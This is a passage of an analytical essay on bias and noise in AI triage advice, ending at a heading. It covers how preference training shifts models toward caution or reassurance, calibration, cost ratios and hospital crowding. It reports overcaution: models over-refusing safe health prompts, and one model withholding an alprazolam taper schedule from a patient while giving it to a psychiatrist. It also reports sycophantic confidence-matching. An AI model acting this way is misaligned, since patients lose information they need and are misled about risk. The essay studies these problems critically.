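If D/b is 1.5, training multiplies the odds of the cautious answer by about 4.5. The table shows the effect on patients who start with different chances of hearing "emergency". If the evaluator scores "emergency" as 1 and the other answer as 0, the variance between runs is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of "emergency".

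| Chance of "emergency" before | Chance after | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| 5% | 19% | 0.048 | 0.154 |
| 20% | 53% | 0.160 | 0.249 |
| 50% | 82% | 0.250 | 0.149 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.160 | 0.050 |

The same reward makes advice noisier for the patient who starts at 5% and more consistent for the one who starts at 50%. With this value of D/b, the variance rises for patients who start below 32% and falls for those who start above it. Training could therefore appear to reduce noise in a test of mostly serious cases, even if it had made advice for people with mild complaints more erratic.

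At zero temperature, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the patient at 5% would never hear "emergency", before or after training. But every patient who started between 18% and 50% would switch from never hearing it to always hearing it.

If D is the same for every case, training doesn't change how patients rank by their chance of hearing "emergency". In signal detection terms, it moves the criterion without changing sensitivity. But people may reward caution more for some patients than for others. Suppose they give caution no advantage for a patient with a 30% chance of hearing "emergency", but an advantage of D/b = 1.5 for a frightened-sounding patient with a 20% chance. The first patient stays at 30% and the second rises to 53%, so their order reverses. Repeating the question would not correct this, because the preference is now part of the model.

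The formula describes an ideal result. Real training usually stops short of it, and a reward model can incorrectly score answers that differ from the ones people rated. "Emergency" also stands for many possible wordings, and the result is exact only if every wording has the same reward advantage.

### What a model says and what probability it reports

A model that says "emergency" more often has not necessarily raised its estimate of the risk. Suppose the reward is 0 for correct advice, −1 for a false alarm and −10 for a missed emergency. For a patient with probability p of needing emergency care, the cautious answer has an average advantage of

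D = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

This is zero at p = 1/11, the threshold when a missed emergency is treated as ten times as bad as a false alarm. If b is 1 and the starting model says "emergency" with probability p, training has the following effect.

| Probability of needing emergency care | Chance of "emergency" before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 3% |
| 9% (1/11) | 9% | 9% |
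| 20% | 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |

The model now recommends hospital far more often for patients above the threshold and slightly less often for those below it. Its recommendations now reflect the raters' priorities, but if asked separately about the risk to the patient in the fourth row, it might still answer 20%.

However, raters can also reward a model for the probability it reports. Suppose a model reports a risk of 5% in half of its runs, 10% in three runs out of ten and 20% in the rest, for an average of 9.5%. If raters find low numbers dismissive, so that each step up adds 0.75 to r/b, training raises the average to about 13%. This can happen even if the model's internal information about the patient hasn't changed.

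Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree after training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to words, the confidence it states, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and poorly calibrated on another. An evaluator therefore needs the model's recommendations and its separately stated probabilities from both before and after training.

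### Opposing pressures on risk judgments

Nothing in RLHF itself favours alarm or reassurance. The direction depends on the sign of D, which depends on what people reward.

Penalties for dangerous reassurance make the directional bias D positive, so the model overstates risk. A developer may heavily penalise a reply that tells someone with a heart attack to take an antacid, but lightly or not at all penalise one that sends someone to hospital unnecessarily. If raters like calm and agreeable replies, D may instead be negative, and the model would understate risk. People who compare two replies usually cannot find out what happened to the patient, so a pleasant tone could influence their ratings more than it should.

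The reward for agreement also depends on the user. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that RLHF can increase sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to match the user's beliefs. D would then be positive for a patient who fears the worst and negative for one who insists nothing is wrong. If D/b is +1.5 for worried users and −1.5 for dismissive ones, a starting chance of 50% becomes 82% for the first group and 18% for the second. With equal numbers of each, training would have created a conditional bias while leaving the average at 50%.

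Some rewards favour confident answers, whatever their conclusion. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that most benchmarks give zero to both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a score but not lower it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites research showing that reward models often score confident answers highly whether or not they are correct. Such rewards could make both alarming and reassuring advice sound more certain than it should.

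### Alignment training and financial risk

Finance provides the most direct evidence that a small amount of training can make a model more cautious. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) fine-tuned five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers without a reward model, so the RLHF formula does not apply directly. They then gave the models tests that economists use to measure people's attitudes to risk. Mistral 7B changed the most.

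| Test | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars staked on a bet, out of 10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six gambles, 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.05 | 2 |
| Investment in a share index fund, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

In the betting test, the model had a 67% chance of losing its stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. The average gain was 15.5 cents per dollar staked, so a model that maximized average winnings would stake all ten dollars. The prompt stated these odds, so the smaller stake after training probably reflects greater risk aversion rather than a higher estimate of the risk. In triage, the equivalent would be a lower threshold for sending people to hospital.

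Ouyang and colleagues attribute the change to ethical training in general. Training on only harmless, only helpful or only honest examples also made Mistral describe itself as risk-averse every time, and the helpful and honest examples did not contain the word "risk". But the study lacked a control like Kaplan's, such as a copy of Mistral trained on the same number of neutral examples. Any brief training on short, careful answers might have had a similar effect. Fine-tuning also lowered Mistral's score on a sentiment test from 70% to 17%, so it changed more than attitudes to risk.

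Across the five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in a model's score on ethics questions reduces its risk-taking by 2–8%. They fitted this relationship to 500 answers per model on each test, but the change in ethics score has only five values, one for each model. Mistral's ethics score and risk-taking both changed a great deal, while GPT-4o, which already scored above 90% on each kind of ethics question, changed little in either. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few models, regardless of how many answers each one gave. In a separate comparison of models without this extra training, those with better safety rankings tended to avoid risk more, but on two of the tests this relationship explained only 8–9% of the variation in risk rankings.

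#### Investment forecasts after alignment training

The study also included a forecasting task, which is closer to judging a patient's risk. Mistral read excerpts from large American companies' earnings calls and predicted how each company's capital spending would change over the next year, on a scale from −1 (substantial decrease) to +1 (substantial increase). The average forecast was 0.124 before training, 0.050 after training on harmless examples and 0.001 after training on all three kinds.

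This shift may reflect greater pessimism, or the model could have answered "no information is provided" more often. That answer and "no change" both counted as zero, so a model that found nothing relevant in any excerpt would average exactly zero. The forecasts before and after training also had correlations close to zero. If training had lowered every forecast by 0.123, the correlation would have been 1. The fully trained model may have stopped making forecasts for many companies, or it may have ranked them quite differently.

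Forecasts from a version of the model trained only on honest examples were significantly related to companies' later investment, but forecasts from the version trained on all the examples were not. Caution training could likewise improve some judgments of harm and make others less informative, and the average alone would not show which had happened.

It is also unclear which model produced these forecasts. The 2025 version of the paper lists the starting model as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which had already received instruction training and so was not a base model. An earlier version listed a different Mistral model but reported the same averages.

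#### Base models and their released versions

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared true base models with their developers' own instruction-trained versions and found a much smaller shift toward caution. The researchers gave both versions a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, on which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks, using neutral prompts as well as prompts that encouraged aggressive or cautious choices.

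| Model | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-trained | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

With neutral prompts, the trained versions scored about two and four points lower, but all four scores fall within the test's "average" category. Training widened the gap between scores with aggressive and cautious prompts from about 10 points to 27 for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen.

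Ouyang and colleagues had found the opposite for Mistral. When told to seek risk, the original model staked $8.16 of its $10, but the version trained on all three kinds of example staked nothing. Training did not always reduce the response, since the version trained only on harmless examples staked $9.00. The two studies' results may differ because a developer's instruction training contains many examples of following instructions, while 178 similar examples can teach a model one narrow way of answering. If triage models resemble those tested by Wang and colleagues, a product's hidden instructions could affect its bias more than the tendency left by training does.

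Training made the models slightly more cautious and their choices considerably more predictable. When the researchers fitted standard economic models to choices between two gambles, the best economic model predicted 70% of the base Llama model's choices and 94% of the trained version's. For Qwen, the figures were 75% and 83%. The comparison covers only two pairs of models, and it does not isolate the effect of RLHF because it combines every stage of training after text prediction.

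### Omission bias and the preference for "no"

Training a model as a chatbot also seems to affect its moral advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with people on moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing even when action would help more people. Most models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

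Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that the way tests presented the options had distorted earlier results. Even replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. Cheung and colleagues addressed part of this problem by using logically equivalent versions of each dilemma, which let them separate a preference for inaction from a preference for "no". They found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

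Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of the biases. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases. The pretrained version had neither, nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Since Centaur also had further training, further training does not always produce these biases.

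This is better evidence about cause than a comparison with the pretrained model alone, but it comes from one model family and does not show which part of the chatbot training was responsible. Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model for chatbot use had induced the biases. The abstract of the paper's 2024 version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, is more cautious, stating that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* presents preliminary evidence that another bias, a tendency to favour options with higher relative rewards, can appear without fine-tuning or human feedback.

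Omission bias, a preference for inaction, could push medical advice either way. Calling an ambulance is an action and waiting at home is an omission, so the bias would make advice more reassuring. But if training treats reassurance as the risky act and referral as the safe default, the bias could increase referrals.

The effect of a preference for "no" depends on how the question is worded. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend hospital or home for a patient, and training then adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "no". The model would recommend hospital 18% of the time if asked "Should this patient go to hospital?" and 82% of the time if asked "Is it safe for this patient to stay at home?"

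### Effects on calibration and sensitivity to wording

Instruction training often makes models more accurate but less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models with their base versions on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase in calibration error was 0.02 for the largest Llama model and 0.32 for the smallest Gemma model. Presenting the questions in the models' usual chat format added another 0.027 to the calibration error.

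The RLHF formula suggests how this can happen even when people reward only accuracy. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If "emergency" has probability p of being correct, its average advantage over the other answer is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Suppose also that the model starts out giving this answer with probability p. With b equal to one third, training would raise a starting chance of 80% to 96% and lower one of 20% to 4%. The model becomes more accurate because it gives the likelier answer more often. But anyone who reads the 96% as the probability that the answer is correct will be overconfident, because that probability is still 80%.

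This change makes high risks look higher and low risks look lower, which is the reverse of compression, so it doesn't consistently raise or lower risk estimates. Cruz and colleagues found a similar difference between base and instruction-trained models when they tested income predictions. In a population where most people have a low risk, this overconfidence would lower the average estimate.

When asked to state their confidence, the trained versions were usually still less well calibrated. They were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. A chatbot that has told a patient not to worry might therefore overstate its confidence if the patient asks how sure it is.

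Trained models may also change their answers more when a question is reworded. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge collections. It measured how much of the variation in answers came from changing the wording rather than from repeating the same question.

| Wordings × answers to each | Expected if wording had no effect | First collection: base / chat | Second collection: base / chat |
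|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% / 38.0% | 25.5% / 32.1% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% / 53.5% | 53.4% / 54.6% |

The share of variation due to wording was higher for the chat version in every comparison, but the difference nearly disappeared with six wordings. A higher share also does not prove that paraphrases changed the chat model's answers more. RLHF can reduce the variation between runs, so that the same amount of variation between wordings makes up a larger share of the total.

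Cox and colleagues tested how well variation among 12 answers separated right answers from wrong ones, and found that using several wordings helped the chat model more than the base model. In the first collection, spreading the answers over six wordings raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.84 for the chat version but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. A trained model's consistency on one wording may therefore be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. The model is old and the questions had factual answers, so the size of this effect in current triage systems is unknown.

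### Over-refusal in health tasks

A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request because the request resembles a dangerous one. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical test in which models refused some safe prompts and complied with some harmful ones. Training that rewards refusal could therefore make a model less useful without making it reliably safe.

In their own study, they use the term for a different problem. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reviewed proposed drugs for 500 invented lung cancer patients. In 60 cases the drug suited the tumour, but the patient was frail or had already had extensive treatment, so the correct label was "partially supported". Across the eight set-ups, the models failed to choose this label in 83–100% of these cases, although the instructions defined it.

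Ashrafi and colleagues call these errors "clinical over-refusal", but the errors do not show a clear tendency toward caution. GPT-4o with a checklist labelled 31 of the 60 drugs "supported", which was too permissive, and 29 "unsupported", which was too strict. If the labels are one level apart, the average error is 0.03 levels in the permissive direction. The model gave none of the drugs the middle label, and the study did not test whether training caused this.

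True refusals can also distort a measured shift. Suppose a system rates 60 of 100 mild cases one level too high and the other 40 correctly, for an average error of +0.60. After caution training, it refuses to rate 20 of the cases it had rated correctly. The average error on the remaining 80 is +0.75, although none of their ratings changed. OpenEvidence refused only milder cases, so this could happen in practice. An evaluator should report refusals separately and compare ratings only for cases that both versions answered.

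### How strong the causal case is

Fairly good evidence shows that further training can change how willing a model is to take a risk or recommend action. The Mistral experiment changed the training directly, and the comparison with Centaur suggests that the content of the training matters. The evidence that ordinary preference training makes models overestimate harm is much weaker. None of these studies tested a model on the same patient cases before and after caution training, or compared its estimates of harm at those two points.

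Some results from finished chatbots are consistent with training that rewards caution. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots differed mainly in where they placed the boundaries between urgency levels. Each developer's training could have caused this by adding a different constant to the log-odds of urgent answers. But differences in the text the models were first trained on, or in the instructions given to each product, could also produce this pattern.

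Other results are harder to explain by a general increase in caution. Linzmayer and colleagues compared answer formats and found that models gave less urgent advice in conversation than when they chose an urgency level. People usually rate chatbots on conversational replies, so if training rewarded alarm, those replies should show it. Models also tend to grade replies to distressed people too leniently, although general caution should make them stricter. Both results would make more sense if training rewarded reassuring language in some settings and referrals in others. But the models also had different tasks in each format, so this is only a possible explanation.

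Developers could test the causes directly because they have copies of their models from before and after each stage of training. They publish little that would help outsiders do the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none gave calibration results. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 described how RLHF affected calibration.

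Independent researchers could still run the paired test described earlier on open models, using the psychiatric cases and the probabilities that each version assigns to the four urgency levels. If the base model already overrated the middle levels by about half a level, the bias would more likely come from the text it was originally trained on. If the bias appeared only after preference training, and not in a copy trained for equally long on neutral answers, the evidence that preference training caused it would be much stronger. Base models follow instructions less reliably, so the researchers would also need to check that both versions could do the task. Otherwise they might think the model had changed how it judges patients when it had only become better at understanding the question.

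## What directional errors and noise cost

A bias harms people only when it changes a recommendation. Doubling a patient's estimated risk of a heart attack makes no difference if the system would have sent them to hospital anyway. To compare systems by their consequences, an evaluator has to count each one's missed cases and false alarms and decide how bad each kind of error is.

### How a shift changes the cost ratio

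If a system misses M cases and raises F false alarms among n people, then

expected cost per case = (M × C_FN + F × C_FP) / n

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes this measure alongside net benefit, which is more common in medical studies. Net benefit is the share of people whom a system correctly selects for treatment, minus t/(1 − t) times the share it selects unnecessarily, where t is the threshold. If t matches the cost ratio, net benefit equals the share of people who have the condition minus the expected cost per case divided by C_FN, so the two measures rank systems in the same order.

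Shifting every risk estimate by a constant d on the log-odds scale has the same effect on decisions as multiplying the intended cost ratio R by e^d, because ln R + d = ln(R × e^d).

With an intended ratio of 10:1, the system should act when the true risk is above 9.1%. If d = 1, it acts above about 3.5%, as if the ratio were about 27:1. If d = −1, it acts only above 21%, as if the ratio were 3.7:1.

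The upward shift changes the advice only for people whose true risk is between 3.5% and 9.1%, so the harm it does depends on how many people are in that range. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* likewise notes that miscalibration reduces net benefit most when it affects risks close to the treatment threshold.

### Three systems in one population

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 490 need emergency care. Three systems each advise a person to go to hospital when their estimate of that person's risk exceeds 9.1%, the threshold for a 10:1 ratio. The accurate system's estimates equal each person's true risk. The shifted system adds 1 to the log-odds of every estimate. The noisy system adds or subtracts 1 with equal chance, independently for each person.

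| True risk | People | Emergencies | Accurate system sends | Shifted system sends | Noisy system sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 60 | none | none | none |
| 5% | 3,000 | 150 | none | all | half |
| 20% | 800 | 160 | all | all | half |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | all | all | all |

The comparison assumes that everyone follows the advice, that every missed case does the same harm, that every false alarm does the same harm, and that the hospital never fills up. Harm is measured in units of one false alarm.

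| System | People sent | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost at 10:1 | Total cost at 30:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,000 | 210 | 720 | 2,820 | 7,020 |
| Shifted | 4,000 | 60 | 3,570 | 4,170 | 5,370 |
| Noisy | 2,100 | 215 | 1,825 | 3,975 | 8,275 |

The shifted system's errors do the most harm of the three if a missed case is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and the least if it is 30 times as bad. It becomes less harmful than the noisy system at a ratio of about 11:1 and less harmful than the accurate one at 19:1.

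The shifted system does best at 30:1 only because all three systems still use the threshold for 10:1, which is too high, and its bias happens to make up for that. With the right threshold for 30:1, about 3.2%, the accurate system would send the same 4,000 people and have the same cost, 5,370.

The shifted and noisy systems have the same mean squared error, 1, on the log-odds scale. By the error identity, bias and noise of the same size contribute equally to that error, but their consequences here differ. The noisy system misses about as many emergencies as the accurate one, because it catches 75 more among people with a 5% risk and misses 80 more among those with a 20% risk. But it raises two and a half times as many false alarms.

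A large enough shift can make a system worse than having none. If d were 2.3, the system would send all 10,000 people, at a cost of 9,510. At 10:1, the cost of sending nobody would be 4,900. According to *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026), a model does better than treating no one only if the rate of the condition among the people it flags is above the threshold. In the shifted system that rate is 10.75%, just above the 9.1% threshold. Underestimates can make a model worse than treating everyone, because too many of the people it leaves untreated have the condition.

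*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) cites evidence that the Framingham score, which estimates the risk of heart disease, overestimates risk in both women and men and becomes harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher. Doctors often start statins at a lower threshold, 7.5–10%, according to *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024), so the overestimate does not necessarily make the score harmful in ordinary use.

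### A reversal in hospital data

Data from an emergency department in Hong Kong show a similar reversal. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) compared nurses' original triage with two versions of DeepSeek-V3. One version used only a prompt, and the other also looked up triage guidelines and similar past cases. For 226 patients, the researchers knew how serious the illness had turned out to be.

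They gave 2 penalty points for each patient who needed admission or substantial treatment but was rated non-urgent, and 1 point for each mild case rated urgent or immediate. Rating one of the most severely ill patients non-urgent would have added 5 points, but neither the nurses nor either version of the model made that error. The first row below gives the published totals, and the other rows apply higher weights to the same errors.

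| Points for a serious case rated non-urgent | Nurses | Model alone | Model with guidelines and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 46 | 31 |
| 5 | 83 | 70 | 49 |
| 10 | 148 | 110 | 79 |

With the published weights, the nurses did slightly better than the model alone. They rated 13 serious cases non-urgent, compared with 8 for the model, but overrated 18 mild cases, compared with 30 for the model. The nurses do worse than the model alone once each underrated serious case counts for more than 2.4 points. The version with guidelines and past cases has the lowest total in every row, so the choice of weights matters less when comparing it with the others. Its advantage over the nurses was not statistically significant with the published weights.

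These totals combine observed illness with assumed costs. Neither version of the model affected anyone's treatment, so the study does not show that using either would reduce harm.

### When everyone gets the same error

Independent errors partly cancel in the total demand for care. The noisy system wrongly sends 1,500 people with a 5% risk to the hospital and wrongly tells 400 people with a 20% risk to stay at home, so the hospital receives 1,100 more people than it would with the accurate system. The errors don't cancel completely because far more people are just below the threshold than just above it. The partial cancellation also doesn't help a person with an emergency whom the system told to stay at home.

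The hospital can at least plan for this demand, because if the same 10,000 people asked the noisy system again, it would usually send between about 2,040 and 2,160 of them. But suppose the system instead chose at random each day whether to add 1 to everyone's estimate or subtract 1 from it. It would then overwhelm the hospital with 4,000 people on some days and send only 200 on others, when it would miss 370 of the 490 emergencies. The formula would still give an average of 3,975 at a 10:1 ratio.

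A permanent bias is like having one of these days every day. Using a mix of products would not remove the bias if they all err in the same direction, as the 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test did. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the definitions of the urgency levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead, the chatbots still overrated urgency in 39.6% of trials and underrated it in 1.4%.

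Many people now use AI before deciding whether to seek care. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41%, or about 13% of all adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Alamoudi and colleagues report that patients in England sent general practices 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier. If one AI system assessed all of those requests and wrongly recommended urgent care for an additional 1% of them, that would be 83,000 more wrong recommendations in a month.

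### Harm from crowding and delay

Under-triage delays care for the patient who gets the wrong advice, and over-triage can delay it for other patients by filling the waiting room. In the Hong Kong hospital, urgent patients typically wait about 32 minutes and non-urgent patients about 240, so rating an urgent patient one group too low could add nearly three and a half hours to their wait.

*Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* (2022), the largest study of such delays, compared deaths within 30 days with the number expected among patients admitted through every major emergency department in England over two years. According to the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), the death rate was 8% higher than expected among patients who waited six to eight hours and 10% higher among those who waited eight to twelve. There was one extra death for every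 82 patients delayed by six to eight hours.

Smaller studies point the same way:

- In *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients*, 30-day mortality was 44% higher among patients who took more than four hours to reach the ward, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and several further factors.
- *Delayed Admission to the Intensive Care Unit and Mortality*, a meta-analysis, found 61% higher odds of death when intensive care began late, although its studies defined "late" in different ways.
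- At a Canadian teaching hospital, delays of more than 12 hours went with 12.4% longer stays and 11.0% higher inpatient costs, as Huang, Thind and colleagues (2010) found in *The impact of delays to admission from the emergency department*.
- Crowding also went with more deaths within ten days among patients who were not critically ill in the Finnish study by Eidstø, Ylä-Mattila and colleagues (2023), *Emergency department crowding increases 10-day mortality for non-critical patients*.

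These are measured outcomes, but all the studies are observational, and patients who wait longer may differ in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. None of the studies tested AI advice. Extra arrivals are only one cause of crowding. Britain's Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM, 2022) attributes most long delays to "exit block", in which patients cannot leave the department because the hospital has no bed for them. *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding* also lists waits for a bed among the most important causes. A chatbot that sends many people with minor complaints to the emergency department may therefore lengthen the queue to see a doctor but have little effect on the waits for a bed that the English study measured.

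Nobody has yet measured every step from biased AI advice to harm. Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed triage tools in primary care and found that none of the four eligible studies had assessed adverse events.

### Whether people follow the advice

Bad advice changes demand for care only if people act on it. The best-known figure on people's intention to do so comes from the Dutch phone app described earlier, which tells people whether to contact a doctor. In *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application*, Verzantvoort, Teunis and colleagues (2018) report that 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow the app's advice. That was six of the ten users over-triaged in the comparison with nurses, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

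A larger group of 4,456 users answered the same question in the app, whether or not its advice was right.

| Advice | Intended to follow it |
|---|---|
| See own doctor during the day | 75% |
| Care for oneself at home | 67% |
| Contact the out-of-hours clinic | 61% |
| Wait and see | 56% |

The study recorded intentions, and many people may not have acted on them, just as many users of the American COVID-19 tool did not follow its emergency advice.

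An evaluator also has to know what people would have done if given different advice. If 60% of people go to hospital when a system tells them to, and 20% go even when it tells them to stay at home, changing the advice changes the behaviour of only 40%. In the invented population, the shifted system would then cause 1,200 extra visits rather than 3,000.

A tool that often over-triages could even reduce visits if the people who use it are more cautious than it is. In *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients*, 378 less urgent patients had already come to the emergency department, and an app advised 164 of them to see a general practitioner or no doctor at all. The study did not test whether these patients would have stayed away or whether they would have been safe, so the reduction in visits is a projection.

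People can also fail to use a model's good advice. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which people who used language models did no better than a control group, although the models alone identified the relevant condition 94.9% of the time. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 101 American physicians in which access to GPT-5.4 improved their treatment plans, but they often left out appropriate steps that the model had suggested.

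### Harmful omissions and harmful actions

The main part of Wu and colleagues' study compares the harm of doing too little with the harm of doing the wrong thing. It uses 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants of those cases. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible steps, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for the harm of taking each step wrongly or leaving it out. The researchers then checked which steps 20 language models and four clinical AI tools recommended.

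Following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9–24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

This supports treating missed care as a serious harm, but it does not establish a cost ratio. The raters judged potential harm rather than harm that patients experienced. They also ignored financial costs and effects on the health system, so a needless scan counted against a model only if it could hurt the patient. The automated grader often marked a step as missing when the answer only implied it. An omission in this study is also different from under-triage, since a model could refer someone urgently to a specialist and still omit an important test.

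Caution can lead a model to leave out information that a person needs. In one of Gringras's test cases, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left, an anti-anxiety drug that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, and the family doctor will not prescribe the drug. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five runs, although it warned about seizures and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, it gave a schedule every time.

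Across five models, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse for omissions than answers to doctors, on a scale from 0 to 4. With a second automated grader, the gap was 0.22 points. The two graders' scores for individual answers differed widely. Gringras chose cases in which caution conflicts with the patient's needs, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often such omissions occur in ordinary use. But they show that referring someone to a doctor is not always the safe choice, especially if the person has already said that no doctor is available.

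A cautious model may also recommend care when it should first ask a question. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on cases in which a patient reveals information gradually. The prompt told the models to be brief, safe and focused on action. When the right response was to ask for more details, only 33.5% of answers asked without also making a recommendation. The cost formula leaves out such questions, though a patient can answer one in a minute and the answer could prevent either kind of error.

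### The argument for deliberate over-caution

If a missed case is far worse than a false alarm, a system should accept many false alarms to avoid missing one. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) gives the example of a guideline group that recommends more aggressive treatment for heart attack patients whose risk of dying within 30 days is above 2%. This threshold implies that the group would accept 49 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. A chatbot has a further reason for caution, because a nurse can correct its false alarm by sending the person home, but nobody may discover a case it missed in time.

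Uncertainty about the cost ratio can strengthen the argument for caution. Suppose a developer thinks ratios of 10:1 and 30:1 are equally likely to be right. In the invented population, the accurate system with its 10:1 threshold would have an average cost of 4,920, and the shifted system 4,770. The shifted system's average is slightly lower because its caution reduces the cost at 30:1 by more than it raises the cost at 10:1.

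This justifies a low threshold, not inflated estimates. A shift of 1 in log-odds turns a true risk of 10% into a reported risk of 23%, which could mislead a patient deciding about something else, such as whether to have an operation. Caution hidden in the estimates also multiplies when several people add it. If a developer, a hospital and a doctor each double the odds to be safe, an intended ratio of 10:1 becomes 80:1, and the effective threshold falls from 9.1% to 1.2%. A patient with a 2% risk would then be sent to hospital, though none of the three may have wanted that.

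Limited capacity weakens the case for a low threshold. The formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but an unnecessary visit to a full emergency department also delays other patients. If this makes each false alarm three times as harmful, the ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false alarm falls from 30:1 to 10:1, and the shifted system goes from doing the least total harm in the invented population to doing the most. The right threshold may therefore be higher when the department is crowded.

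Unneeded care can also hurt the patient. Wu and colleagues list advanced scans, opioid painkillers and emergency room visits as inappropriate for a simple urinary infection. Verzantvoort and colleagues warn that over-triage can cause fear and lead people to treat minor problems as medical ones. Neither study measured how often AI advice leads to such harm.

Finally, people may start to ignore a system that warns too often. Hua and colleagues cite research on hospital software showing that staff override many medication warnings and that frequent alarms can become a safety problem. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that over-triage may similarly reduce trust in chatbots, but they did not test this. In the invented population, if people obey 80% of the accurate system's warnings, 224 of those with emergencies go to hospital. The shifted system gives 430 of them the right warning, but if people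 obeyed less than 52% of its warnings, fewer would go than with the accurate system.

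## Which corrections remove bias and which reduce noise

Averaging repeated answers reduces noise, while recalibrating against recorded outcomes removes bias. A developer who chooses the wrong remedy may leave most of the error in place. The evidence for these remedies is uneven because researchers have tested several only on mathematics, law or general knowledge, not on judgments of harm to people.

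### Averaging repeated runs

Suppose a system rates patients' danger from 0 to 10. Its ratings are 0.5 points too high on average and have a variance of 0.36 between runs. If a user averages K runs, the mean squared error is 0.5² + 0.36/K.

| | 1 run | 4 runs | 9 runs | 36 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| After also subtracting 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

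The error in the first row cannot fall below 0.25, the squared bias, no matter how many runs are added. Similarly, taking the majority answer from three runs barely raised accuracy in the psychiatric test.

Majority votes can make a bias worse while making the advice more consistent. If a model wrongly advises a patient to go to hospital in 60% of runs, a majority vote of three runs will give that advice 65% of the time, and a vote of eleven runs 75% of the time.

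### Panels of different models

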